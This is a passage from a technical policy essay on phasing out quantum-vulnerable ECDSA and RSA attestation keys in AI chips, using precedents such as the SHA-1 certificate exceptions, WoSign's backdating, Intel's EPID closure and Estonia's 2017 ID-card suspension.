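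The argument from Worldpay's honesty fails for a chip whose key an attacker can compute, because the attacker doesn't need the cooperation of the AI cluster's owner, who may be trustworthy. Mozilla's separation of the terminals from everyone else would still be useful. If one customer's verifier accepted certain old chips and all other verifiers refused them, a forged report from those chips could deceive only the customer who had asked for the exception.

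### Checking certificates before signing them

Other payment companies still needed SHA-1 certificates that summer. In June, Google proposed a formal procedure for granting exceptions (Whalley, 2016, *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*), and the payment processor TSYS used it a month later. TSYS requested eight certificates for four servers (*SHA-1 Exception Request to CA/Browser Forum c/o Symantec*, 2016). Since January, it had cut the number of terminals and payment applications that depended on SHA-1 from 300,000 to 60,000.

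TSYS said in its application that if the certificates expired, a shop's terminal would show a communications error, and the merchant would call a help desk that thousands of others were also calling. A software download would take 20 to 45 minutes. Some terminals had too little memory for the new certificate, so the merchant would have to buy a new terminal and wait days for it. A customer without cash would have to leave, which could be serious for someone buying medical supplies.

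Under the new procedure, Symantec had to publish the exact bytes it proposed to sign. The browser makers then had at least ten days to examine the bytes, as Symantec's Dean Coclin (2016) reminded them in *SHA-1 exception application status*. The examination included counter-cryptanalysis, which looks for the traces a collision attack leaves in a file. Coclin had worried that naming the applicant would make it a target. Sleevi (2016) answered in *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure* that the analysis required the full contents of the certificate, which would identify the applicant anyway.

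Reviewers also asked about unexplained random-looking values in the certificates, because a forger could use such data to make two hashes match. TSYS replied in *Application for SHA-1 Issuance* (Coclin, 2016) that the values identified the site where each service ran. Apple, Google and Microsoft all approved the request on 29 July, two days before TSYS needed the certificates, according to *SHA-1 exception application status* (Spann, 2016).

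The procedure could fail if someone signed too early. In *Certificate Incident* (2016), a Symantec employee admitted that the company had mistakenly signed eight SHA-1 certificates on 12 July while preparing a customer's application. The number and date suggest that the customer was TSYS. Symantec revoked the certificates, but a hostile applicant would already have had the signatures it needed.

A similar review wouldn't catch a forged chip attestation, because a signature made with a recovered ECDSA key is an ordinary valid signature, while a collision attack leaves unusual data in the certificate. The risk from the TSYS exception also stopped growing once Symantec had signed the certificates, since a later collision could not be used against them. An exception for an ECDSA chip gets riskier every year that verifiers still accept its key.

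TSYS missed the deadline even though Symantec had told it about the change on 1 April 2014. It began planning in January 2015 but did not send its own staff a report of its remaining SHA-1 certificates until 30 November, a month before issuance had to stop. TSYS said that the team that received the notices had not understood how hard it would be to change terminals belonging to so many different owners. It thought that repeated reminders and industry workshops would have helped more than an earlier first notice. A regulator that gives AI companies ten years' notice could have the same problem unless it also requires them to identify the affected chips early.

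### How one exception led to the next

A third processor, First Data, applied in late September 2016. Mozilla agreed, but Symantec complained in *SHA-1 exception request* that the end date was too early to help merchants through the holiday season and January returns. It pointed out that TSYS had until February 2017. A critic then accused Symantec of using an earlier failure to follow the policy as a precedent. Coclin (2016) replied in *SHA-1 exception request* that the browser makers had discussed and approved the TSYS date in public.

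Ayer had predicted this kind of argument in February. But the exceptions remained few, and they covered servers that browsers didn't visit, so they did not delay the browsers' refusal of SHA-1. An exception for AI chips would be harder to contain if thousands of owners had the same chip model and the same reason for asking.

First Data's *SHA-1 exception request* also described a useful way to find customers who had not upgraded. From October, the company planned "Short Burst" upgrades, switching its servers to SHA-2 for short periods at varying times of day. Terminals that still depended on SHA-1 would fail during each burst, prompting their owners to act before the final switch. A verifier could do the same by rejecting old chips' attestations for an hour at a time in the months before the cut-off date.

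Terminals that still depended on SHA-1 would fail during each temporary switch away from it, prompting their owners to act before the final switch. A verifier could likewise refuse old chips for an hour at a time in the months before the cut-off date.

The card network Visa had in effect ordered an issuance stop without a final cut-off date. According to a message quoted in Markham (2016), *SHA-1 exception request*, manufacturers had to stop selling terminals without SHA-2 support by 30 April 2017, but merchants could keep using any they had bought before then.

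### Firefox's reversal and the exemption for private roots

On 1 January 2016, Firefox 43 began rejecting SHA-1 certificates dated after the issuance stop. Mozilla expected few people to notice. But products that intercept a user's connections, such as some antivirus programs and security scanners, replace each website's certificate with one they create on the spot, and some still used SHA-1. Users of those products could not open any secure site in Firefox. According to a bug report on Mozilla's tracker, a consumer-profiling tool called Simmons Connect caused one such failure.

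These users couldn't get the fix automatically either, because Firefox downloaded its updates over the same kind of secure connection. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016) told them on 6 January to install the newest version by hand, using another browser or an unaffected copy of Firefox. That version accepted new SHA-1 certificates again.

The reversal did little to weaken security, because Firefox had been checking the start date written in the certificate, which a forger can choose. Ayer gave the example of a certificate that researchers had forged with an MD5 collision. The CA had dated the original November 2008, but the researchers dated their forgery July 2004. A verifier that went back to accepting ECDSA after someone had built a CRQC would lose much more security. It could avoid Firefox's predicament by ensuring that a chip can get new firmware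 or a new certificate without first passing the check it now fails.

Firefox 48 resumed enforcing its SHA-1 ban on 1 August 2016, but only for publicly trusted CAs, according to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*. A company could keep issuing SHA-1 certificates under a root it had installed on its own computers. A forgery under such a root can deceive only computers with that root installed, and an attacker would first have to get the company's CA to sign something. The company that chose to keep SHA-1 would therefore bear most of the risk.

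Worldpay would not have needed an exception if its terminals had relied on a private root. Coclin explained in Markham's thread that device makers had copied public roots into their products a decade or more earlier, usually without telling the CAs. Vendors who didn't fully trust one another would have had difficulty running a shared private system. TSYS listed private certificates as one way it might avoid the same problem in future.

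Copying this exemption for private roots would defeat the purpose of a cut-off for AI chips. NVIDIA's root certificate is not in any browser's list of public roots, so every NVIDIA GPU would be exempt. A narrower exemption could work for owners who check their own chips to protect their own secrets, because they would bear the loss from a forgery. It would not be safe for regulators or cloud customers, who would be relying on someone else's decision to keep trusting the old signatures. A new certificate under the owner's root wouldn't help them, because the chip would still sign with the same ECDSA key.

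### WoSign's backdated certificates

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, got round the ban on issuing SHA-1 certificates by backdating them. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* identifies 62 SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015 that Mozilla believed WoSign had created later, mostly in 2016. Browsers that rejected only SHA-1 certificates dated 1 January 2016 or later would accept them.

A researcher, Christiaan Ottow, reported the first sign on 1 July 2016, according to Wilson, in *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*. StartCom, another CA, had a new service for issuing certificates automatically. By changing one value in a request, he got it to produce SHA-1 certificates from WoSign with the December date. Mozilla then looked for others and found several kinds of evidence:

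- 20 December was a Sunday. WoSign's staff normally issued this type of certificate by hand, during working hours on working days, but the times on the 62 were spread over all 24 hours.
- Six certificates contained timestamps from public certificate logs that were 10 to 28 days later than the stated date. A CA has to obtain such a timestamp before it signs the finished certificate, so WoSign could not have signed these on 20 December. Three of the timestamps were from January 2016.
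- Many of the others had a SHA-256 counterpart for the same site, issued in 2016. This was weaker evidence, since a customer could have come back for a second certificate.

The investigators also found two similar certificates from StartCom for Tyro, an Australian payment processor. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and its usual CA had already supplied a SHA-256 replacement. But on 8 June a SHA-1 certificate from StartCom appeared in a public log. It too was dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla concluded that Tyro had probably needed SHA-1 for its terminals and that StartCom had backdated the certificates to avoid the public exception process. WoSign had bought StartCom in November 2015 without disclosing the purchase.

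WoSign at first conceded that it had wrongly issued eight of the 62 and blamed software faults for the six with log timestamps. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). Mozilla's team proposed to stop trusting new certificates from WoSign and StartCom for at least a year, and to readmit the companies only after new audits and a review of their code. Mozilla announced its decision in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, and spared existing certificates to avoid breaking the sites that used them. Because this again relied on the dates WoSign wrote in its certificates, Mozilla warned that any further backdating would immediately and permanently end trust in both companies' roots.

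These certificates were less safe than Worldpay's because nobody outside the two companies could inspect them before they were signed, and for a time anyone who found the right setting could request one. WoSign's long serial numbers would still have made forgery harder if they were as random as the company claimed.

A chip maker could backdate device certificates in the same way to sell ECDSA-only chips after an issuance stop. Verifiers could prevent this by requiring each certificate to have a timestamp from before the stop, signed by an independent log with a post-quantum algorithm. A penalty like Mozilla's would be harder to impose, because distrusting the maker would also disable attestation for its honest customers. A website could move from WoSign to another CA, but the owner of an NVIDIA GPU can't get its device certificate from anyone else. The threat of a penalty also wouldn't deter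 an attacker who had recovered the maker's signing key and had no business to lose.

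## What deployed AI chips sign with and what could replace it

A realistic deadline for AI chips depends on which parts of the chip and its supporting services can change after sale. A website owner who lost a certificate could get another the same day, but a chip owner can do only what the maker still allows. Makers describe their certificate chains in some detail but often leave out the signature algorithm, which has to be inferred from related products.

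### The algorithms in use

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU can't protect a customer's data on its own. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the host processor needs similar protection, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably in its newer form, SEV-SNP. The customer therefore relies on two attestations, one from the processor and one from the GPU. In *Q-Day survival guide*, a June 2026 talk for the software company Red Hat, Savage lists the attestation keys of both TDX and SEV-SNP as ECDSA keys. The virtual machine on the processor holds the customer's data before any of it reaches the GPU, so an attacker who could forge the processor's attestation could steal the data even if the GPU had a post-quantum key.

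The evidence for the GPUs is less direct, because Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper leaves algorithms out of scope. NVIDIA's other products suggest ECDSA with a 384-bit key. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, reproduces a certificate with such a key, which NVIDIA uses to sign reference measurements for its ConnectX-7 network cards. NVIDIA's *Attestation C SDK*, a programmers' toolkit, includes a function with "es384" in its name, the usual label for ECDSA with the P-384 curve. Neither proves which kind of key is in a GPU's fuses. But Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, writes that none of the keys and roots in hardware attestation are post-quantum, and Shor's algorithm breaks both RSA and ECDSA.

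The verification services add their own signatures. Intel signs its service's tokens with PS384, a form of RSA. Alibaba Cloud's *How remote attestation works* lists only RS256, an older form of RSA.

| Product | Signed item | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Attestation report | ECDSA |
| Intel processors with TDX | Attestation report | ECDSA |
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Report and certificates | Probably ECDSA with P-384 (the white paper does not say) |
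| NVIDIA "VR NVL" switch trays, apparently for the Rubin generation | Identity certificates | Not stated on NVIDIA's download page |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-7 network cards | Reference measurements | ECDSA with a 384-bit key |
| NVIDIA's verification service | Token | Possibly ECDSA with P-384 |
| Intel's verification service | Token | RSA (PS384) |
| Alibaba Cloud's verification service | Token | RSA (RS256) |

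The ConnectX-7 certificate is valid from the start of 2025 to the end of 2039. It expires four years after NIST plans to disallow ECDSA and eight years after the NSA's deadline for using its new algorithms. A verifier that checked only expiry dates would keep accepting it after both deadlines.

### What the maker can change after sale

The service's tokens are the easiest part for NVIDIA to replace. Software that checks a token can fetch the public key from NVIDIA online, so NVIDIA can introduce a new key without changing any chip. NVIDIA also changes the service often. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025), the service went through four versions of its programming interface between July 2023 and April 2025, and an update in August 2025 broke compatibility with older client software.

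One of these updates is a useful precedent for a cut-off date. Until December 2024, a GPU with a pre-release driver could pass the attestation check even though NVIDIA had put the certificate for that driver's reference measurements on hold. Since then, the check fails unless the customer's software asks for an exception in its request. NVIDIA could likewise refuse ECDSA-only chips by default and allow exceptions on request. It could also use those requests to see which customers still depended on the old chips.

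Other software has to change too. Savage gives the example of Trustee, an open-source service that checks attestations and releases keys to protected software containers. It signs its tokens with Ed25519, another elliptic-curve scheme, and its developers are waiting for a standard way to put post-quantum signatures into that type of token. Some services also rely on tokens signed by others. When a customer asks for a combined check, Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and embeds NVIDIA's signed token in its own. If only Intel switched to ML-DSA, an attacker who could forge NVIDIA's token and slip it into that exchange would get Intel's post-quantum signature on a false result.

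NVIDIA can also re-sign its reference measurements, and it sometimes has to revise them for chips already in use. When a memory channel in a Hopper GPU fails, a repair procedure can permanently disable the channel by programming fuses. This changes the chip's measurements, and NVIDIA warns that healthy GPUs may then fail attestation with older drivers. NVIDIA signs the measurements for its network products through a separate three-level certificate chain, so those measurements would need their own new root.

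Status responses are in a similar position, since NVIDIA signs them on its own servers. But a better signature helps only if the customer checks it. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes the option "-noverify", which tells the program not to check the signature on the response. The option may be there only to keep the example simple, but a customer who copied the command into a real system would accept a response that someone could forge today without a quantum computer.

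The intermediate certificates are partly replaceable. On the H100, a Hopper GPU, three of the five certificates come from the driver rather than the GPU, so NVIDIA could distribute new ones with a driver update. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar division for BlueField-3, a network processor, whose chain has six levels:

| Certificates | Where they are | Replaceable after sale? |
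|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 | In the updatable firmware image | Yes |
| Level 4 | In write-protected memory, since production | Not on the device |
| Levels 5 and 6 | In temporary memory, created at each start | Yes, if the firmware can create a different kind |

Replacing only the upper certificates would stop an attacker from creating identities for chips that don't exist. NVIDIA could sign a new identity certificate for each existing GPU's old key, using ML-DSA under an ML-DSA root. Verifiers would then download that certificate instead of using the one stored on the GPU. To forge reports, an attacker would have to break each GPU's device key separately.

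This stopgap needs no new hardware. NVIDIA would need a reliable list of the device keys it has issued, which it presumably kept when it made the certificates. It could also collect the keys as customers use its service, since it already records the certificates that identify their GPUs. The list would have to be complete before anyone could forge an entry. Only NVIDIA could do this for products that use its external roots of trust (separate security chips that check a device's firmware), because it does not support other companies' certificates on them. BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' own certificate chains, but using a different chain does not change the algorithm of the key that signs the report.

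The device key and the boot code in read-only memory cannot be replaced. Some fuses can still be programmed after sale, as memory repair shows, but a chip may not have spare fuses for a second device key. The boot code limits what an update can achieve because it controls which firmware the chip will run. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that this code checks the signature on the first updatable firmware, which then helps check the next. If that signature uses a vulnerable algorithm, an attacker who recovers NVIDIA's signing key can write firmware that every such chip will accept.

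### Could new firmware give an old chip a post-quantum key?

Creating the key is the easier part, because software can compute an ML-DSA key pair from a 32-byte secret seed. New firmware might be able to derive that seed the way the H100 derives its attestation key, from a fused secret and firmware measurements.

Whether this would be secure depends on what the fused secret is. If it is the private device key itself, an attacker who computed that key from the public certificate could combine it with the firmware measurements, which are not secret, to work out the new seed. If the chip instead derives the device key from a separate fused secret through a one-way function, recovering the device key reveals nothing about the new seed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the device key as burned into the fuses, which suggests the first design, but NVIDIA keeps the details proprietary.

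Suppose the chip does have a suitable secret. Someone must still vouch for the new key, and a certificate signed with the old device key would leave the chain dependent on ECDSA. NVIDIA could avoid this by enrolling the chips again while their old keys were still safe:

1. NVIDIA distributes firmware that creates an ML-DSA key and puts a hash of the public key in the GPU's attestation report.
2. NVIDIA's service sends the GPU a fresh nonce and checks the report's ECDSA signature, including the measurement of the new firmware.
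3. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the ML-DSA key under a new ML-DSA root.
4. From then on, verifiers accept only reports signed with the ML-DSA key.

An attacker who later recovered the ECDSA key could not use it to pass step 4, but every chip would have to complete the process before anyone had a CRQC. A GPU that stayed in a warehouse until then, or whose owner never installed the update, could not enrol remotely afterwards because NVIDIA could not tell it from a forgery. Its owner might have to send it back for physical inspection.

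Firmware updates would complicate the scheme, because if the ML-DSA key depended on every piece of firmware, each update would produce a different key and the chip would have to enrol again. BlueField-3's certificate design offers a way to avoid this. Its level 5 certificate covers the hardware configuration and the first updatable code, and its level 6 certificate covers the rest of the running firmware. In a post-quantum version, the maker could enrol the level 5 key once, and the chip could use it to certify a new level 6 key at each start. Only a change to the first updatable code would then require another enrolment.

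Forged firmware is harder to deal with. If hardware or read-only code mixes the fused secret with the firmware's measurement and then hides the secret, malicious firmware has a different measurement and gets a different key, so the enrolled key remains safe. If updatable firmware can read the secret, an attacker can write firmware that copies it. This attack requires control of the machine as well as a recovered signing key. That would stop many outsiders but not a data-centre owner under inspection, so a regulator would need to know how NVIDIA protects the secret before trusting an enrolled chip. Public sources disagree even on which part of the GPU handles attestation. NVIDIA's patents assign it to one security processor on the chip, and a talk by its engineers assigns it to another.

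The session between the driver and the GPU has a related weakness. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the two sides agree on an encryption key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which Shor's algorithm also breaks. Someone who records the session's traffic today could decrypt it later. The GPU's side of the exchange runs in firmware that comes with the driver, so NVIDIA may be able to fix the exchange on existing chips, even if it cannot fix their device keys.

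### Replacement designs and shipping products

New chips can avoid these problems by having a post-quantum device key from the start. The most direct route is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded. A chip designer can build it into a processor or accelerator as a block of circuitry. Version 2 adds ML-DSA-87 alongside ECDSA with P-384, so a chip could leave the factory with a separate identity for each algorithm. But a founder's support for Caliptra doesn't show that any particular product contains version 2, so a buyer still has to ask for the chip's certificate chain.

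The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is at a similar stage. According to Savage, version 185 of the TPM 2.0 specification includes ML-DSA, but in June 2026 its reference code was unfinished. After that, manufacturers have to build the chips, and then developers have to update the programs that use them. NVIDIA keeps the attestation key of its switch trays in a TPM, so those trays can't get a post-quantum attestation key until someone sells a suitable TPM. SPDM, the protocol a driver uses to request a GPU's report, supports ML-DSA from version 1.4, but the GPU still needs an ML-DSA key to sign with.

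Other post-quantum products don't necessarily give a chip a post-quantum attestation key. Savage mentions NVIDIA's software kit for running post-quantum algorithms quickly on a GPU, Intel's post-quantum accelerators, and secure boot for some AMD programmable chips. A GPU that performs thousands of ML-DSA operations a second for a web server can still have an ECDSA device key. The equipment that chip makers use to sign certificates is further ahead. Savage notes that Entrust's hardware security modules, which certificate authorities use to protect their private keys, already support post-quantum algorithms. A chip maker should therefore be able to sign new intermediate certificates with these algorithms well before it can ship new chips.

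Larger keys and signatures will be a nuisance in all of these designs. An ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes and a signature is 4,627, compared with 96 for an ECDSA signature with P-384. In a chain of five certificates, the keys and signatures would grow from about 1 kilobyte to 36. Valsorda complains that engineers must now fit large signatures into formats made for small ones. He prefers ML-DSA-44, whose signatures are about half the size, but a maker who wants to sell to US national security agencies must use ML-DSA-87.

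Those agencies may also need more than a new signature. Savage notes that both SEV-SNP and TDX protect memory with AES-128, and that TDX uses a 256-bit hash where CNSA 2.0 requires at least 384 bits. He says these are compliance failures rather than vulnerabilities. Valsorda agrees that 128-bit keys are strong enough. If a quantum attacker could perform 2^64 operations in sequence, about as many as an ordinary processor manages in a decade, finding a 128-bit key would still take a circuit of about 2^106 operations, because Grover's algorithm gains little from running on many machines in parallel. Valsorda thinks that bundling longer symmetric keys with the urgent changes could slow those changes. A rule that covered only attestations could leave memory encryption unchanged and let chipmakers concentrate on the device key.

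### How much time the makers have left

In June 2026 Savage found no public timetable from NVIDIA or AMD for moving confidential computing to post-quantum algorithms. Intel had published no schedule for its roots of trust either, although he reports that Intel promised in a keynote the day before his talk to make all its offerings fully post-quantum by 2029. If Intel keeps that promise, buyers may still have to wait until two years after the NSA's purchasing rule takes effect. It is also unclear whether the promise covers processors already sold.

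Savage concluded that all current hardware for confidential computing must be replaced within two to four years. By hardware he means anything that a software or firmware update can't change. He doesn't show how he arrived at that range, but it fits the NSA's phase-out at the end of 2030 and his view that most estimates put the first cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) in or before that year. The NSA's deadline applies to national security systems, so for other systems the need to replace hardware that soon depends on the forecast. More generally, he expects shortages and higher prices if many owners need new machines at once, with delays that could last until after the first CRQC exists. A regulator who set one date for every fleet would add to that rush.

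Valsorda had reached a harsher judgement in April. He had heard of no progress on post-quantum keys for hardware attestation, and new hardware takes years, so he wrote that such systems might not be ready in time and "can't be relied upon". He is a software engineer who helps maintain the cryptography of the Go programming language, so hardware makers could be working on new keys without his knowledge. His argument doesn't require certainty that a CRQC will exist in 2030, because he considers even a modest chance unacceptable for people whose safety is at stake.

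He had to reassess a whole project for this reason and now expects to treat hardware attestation as "barely" an extra layer of defence. A cloud customer could also rely less on attestation by encrypting the most sensitive data before it reaches a rented machine, or by not sending it. A regulator who wants to know what a distant cluster is running has fewer alternatives and would have to budget for on-site inspectors in case the replacement chips are late.

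## How earlier keys built into devices were retired

An AI chip keeps the device key it got at the factory, whereas websites could replace their SHA-1 certificates and payment terminals could often take new software. Four cases from the past decade are closer to that of AI chips. Intel closed the service that checked attestations from its older processors, and Google changed the root certificate for Android attestations. Microsoft's certificates for checking a PC's start-up software expired in 2026. In 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on more than half of its identity cards because of a flaw in their chips.

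| | Intel's EPID service | Android attestation root | Secure Boot certificates | Estonian identity cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Old processors out of support, new ones using ECDSA | Leaked factory keys were disruptive to revoke | Certificates from 2011 reached their expiry dates | Attackers could compute private keys |
| Announced | Undated notice | March 2022, with no date for the change | February 2024 | 2 November 2017 |
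| Cut-off | 2 April 2025 | 10 April 2026 for phones with remotely issued keys, none for factory keys | Expiry from 24 June to 19 October 2026, no date for refusal | Midnight on 3 November 2017 |
| Number of devices | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 760,000 |
| What owners could do | Switch to ECDSA if the processor supported it | Nothing, since phones fetch new certificates themselves | Install Windows updates and sometimes new firmware | Renew online or at a service point |
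| Who refused the old keys | Intel | Nobody | Nobody by default | The Estonian state |
| What broke | Software that still used the service | Verifiers without the new root | Some PCs during the update | Online login and signing, until renewal |

### Intel's closure of its older attestation service

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in a protected part of memory and prove this to someone elsewhere. Older processors signed the proof with the Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) scheme. Intel says each processor in this scheme has its own signing key but belongs to a group. The customer sent the signed proof to Intel's web service, which checked it.

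Intel shut the service down on 2 April 2025. Many of the processors had passed the date after which Intel stops fixing their security problems, and newer ones attested only with ECDSA. Intel did not cite any weakness in EPID. It had said in 2022 that data-centre customers preferred ECDSA because it made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure and gave them more control. ECDSA is also vulnerable to quantum computers, so Intel will have to retire it too.

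Intel said in its advance notice that it had already limited access to the service's test environment from 29 September 2024, six months before the closure. Developers who relied on the test environment could therefore notice the problem before their customers did. Intel offered them a newer verification service or tools for checking ECDSA attestations themselves. Neither would help the owner of a processor that supported only EPID, and Intel did not say how many such processors were still in use.

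Intel could end trust in every EPID attestation on one day because it ran the only service that checked them. With ECDSA, customers have to build their own verification service, an Intel employee said on the company's forum. But these services still depend on data that Intel publishes about each type of processor. After support for a processor ends, Intel marks it at the next revision of its security requirements so that it can no longer get a positive result, though this depends partly on how the verifier requests the data. A maker of AI chips could enforce a cut-off date in the same way, marking chips based on their signature algorithm instead of their support status.

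Central control also makes it easy to postpone a date. Intel postponed using the EPID service to enforce a set of 2022 security updates after feedback from partners and problems on some products, according to Sahira_Intel's *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*. The new target was 18 April 2023 at the latest.

### Android's move away from factory keys

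Android phones can attest that a cryptographic key is stored in secure hardware, which matters for services such as digital car keys. Manufacturers used to load the private attestation keys into phones at the factory. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) explains that Google wanted to stop this because it had to revoke any key that leaked, and the phone's owner could then lose access to the services that relied on it.

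Google's replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, works as follows:

1. The phone generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer reads out only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. When the phone first goes online, it creates new attestation keys and requests certificates for them, signing the request with its permanent private key.
3. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months.
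4. The phone repeats the process when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Because the certificates are so short-lived, Google could change the root without asking owners to do anything. On 1 February 2026 it started issuing certificates under a new ECDSA root with a P-384 key, and since 10 April phones with remotely issued keys have used only that root. Phones with factory keys can't switch, so Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells verifiers to keep trusting the old RSA root as well. Google has not set a date for ending trust in it.

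The change could still break attestation for newer phones. According to Bayton's guide for administrators, *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, any verifier that had not added the new root by 10 April now rejects most modern Android devices. AI chip makers could cause the same problem by shipping chips with a post-quantum root before customers update their verifiers.

Expiry dates won't end trust in the old root soon either. Its original certificate was due to expire on 24 May 2026, but Google had already put the same RSA key into newer certificates, the latest of which is valid until March 2042, more than six years after NIST plans to disallow RSA. The new ECDSA root expires in July 2035. Google also plans to add an ML-DSA root but gives no date.

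Google took longer than planned to phase out factory keys. In 2022, Bires wrote that remote provisioning would become mandatory with Android 13. According to Android Developers, it is optional in Android 15 and the only method for devices that launch with Android 16.

This design would also make an AI chip's permanent key harder to attack with a quantum computer. A phone gives apps only the temporary certificates, not its permanent public key, so an attacker would first have to get that key from somewhere else, such as Google's or the manufacturer's records. An NVIDIA GPU, by contrast, sends the certificate for its permanent key to whoever asks for an attestation. But temporary certificates wouldn't help if the attacker recovered the private key of the root or an intermediate authority.

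### Secure Boot certificates that expired without ending trust

Secure Boot works in the opposite direction from attestation, since the PC checks signatures instead of making them. When it starts, its firmware compares the signature on the start-up software with certificates that the manufacturer stored in it. Windows devices made since 2012 may contain three Microsoft certificates from 2011, which expired in 2026. Microsoft (2025) lists the dates:

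- 24 June for the certificate that authorises changes to a PC's lists of trusted and banned software
- 27 June for the one that covers other companies' start-up software
- 19 October for the one that covers the Windows boot loader

PCs with only the old certificates kept working because firmware accepts signatures from expired certificates, as Microsoft (2026) confirmed. The Linux developer AlmaLinux (2026) told its users that the expiry did not invalidate anything already signed. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* reports that the June dates passed without mass failures.

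The expiry only stopped Microsoft from using the old certificates to sign new start-up components or to ban software later found to be dangerous. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the new certificates still starts and receives ordinary updates, but gradually becomes less secure.

Microsoft had the replacement certificates ready when it first told administrators how to prepare, in February 2024. It also sent the kind of repeated reminders that TSYS had wished for during the SHA-1 transition. Microsoft's list of announcements (2026) includes nine live question sessions between December 2025 and July 2026. Even so, Microsoft was still extending the automatic rollout in November, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026). Centrum.cz notes that Microsoft has not said how many PCs still lack the new certificates.

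Installing the new certificates caused more trouble than the expiry of the old ones. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that some HP firmware updates from April 2026 made business PCs repeatedly prompt users for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Some PCs need new firmware that their makers won't provide. For example, Dell excludes models whose service life ended before 2026, and HP excludes business PCs from 2018 or earlier.

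Microsoft has a separate plan to make PCs refuse software signed under the old Windows certificate. The plan responds to BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023 that replaces a PC's boot software with an older version that Microsoft signed but that has a known flaw. Microsoft first tried to block the flawed versions individually. It then found ways around this block, according to *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (SochiOgbuanya, 2024), and in April 2024 it offered administrators an option to distrust the whole certificate.

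The option is risky for owners. A PC that uses it will no longer start from old recovery disks, and some virtual machines fail to start. Owners can't reverse the change while they keep using Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) promises at least six months' notice before refusing the old certificate becomes compulsory, but by August 2026 it still gave no date. PCs therefore still accept the old certificate by default, more than three years after Microsoft began responding to BlackLotus. The delay is easier to defend because BlackLotus requires physical access or administrator rights.

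As a safeguard, Windows Update will not ban the old certificate on a PC until the new one is in place. An attestation service for AI chips could likewise stop accepting each chip's ECDSA key as soon as that chip has enrolled a post-quantum key, without waiting for the rest of the fleet.

PC makers will soon have to change Secure Boot again. According to Clubic's *Windows 11 27H2 se précise, et Microsoft prépare déjà de grands changements*, Microsoft will let them offer a version in 2027 that combines ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures, and plans to turn it on by default in compatible new PCs in 2028.

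### Estonia's emergency suspension

Estonia faced a threat closer to the quantum one. Some chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak keys, so an attacker with enough computing power could calculate the private key from the public key. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimates that the flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including the security chips in some computers. About 800,000 were in Estonian identity cards, which people use to log in to online services and sign documents.

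Researchers told the authority about the flaw on 30 August 2017. The authority released a software fix on 25 October, and cards issued from that day already had new certificates, according to *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the bank LHV. On 2 November the government decided to suspend the old certificates at midnight the next day. According to *President Kaljulaid*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, the prime minister said the risk had increased because the researchers had published their full work the week before.

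On the day of the suspension, Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight* reported that only 40,000 cards had been updated, about 5% of those affected. The authorities had closed online renewal to most people the evening before. At midnight, 760,000 cards stopped working for online services. SEB's *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017) told the bank's customers that the cards were still valid as physical identification.

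People updated their cards much faster once the old certificates stopped working. ERR's *Ratas* reports that about 180,000 cards had been updated by the following Thursday, most of them online. By the end of March the number had reached 494,000, or 95% of the cards that people used electronically, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). On 1 April 2018 the government permanently revoked the certificates on the remaining cards, almost 300,000. Most of their owners had not used them online for a year, but about 30,000 of the cards had been used at least once. The authority knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

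The authority credits this result partly to its choice to suspend the certificates first, whereas other countries revoked theirs. Estonian cardholders had almost five months to renew, and most could do so from home. The authority also says the damage would have been much worse if the cards' firmware had contained only the flawed cryptographic library. It contained several, which gave the developers an alternative. A suitable secret fused into an AI chip could serve the same purpose.

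### Planned closures compared with an emergency

A replacement existed before the cut-off in all four cases, but in Estonia it had been available for only nine days. That was enough because a card could get a new key without new hardware. Owners of EPID-only processors had to buy another processor to get the replacement. Owners of ECDSA-only AI chips might also have to buy new hardware, so a replacement that exists only in the maker's newest model would not be much help to them on the cut-off date.

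Intel and Estonia could set an exact retirement date because each controlled a service or certificate status that everyone relied on. Google could change what phones sent but depended on many separate verifiers to accept it. Microsoft depended on firmware from many PC makers. NVIDIA falls between these cases because some customers run their own verifiers. Even for those customers, NVIDIA could cut off old chips without a software update if their verifiers already rejected chips that NVIDIA had marked as out of date.

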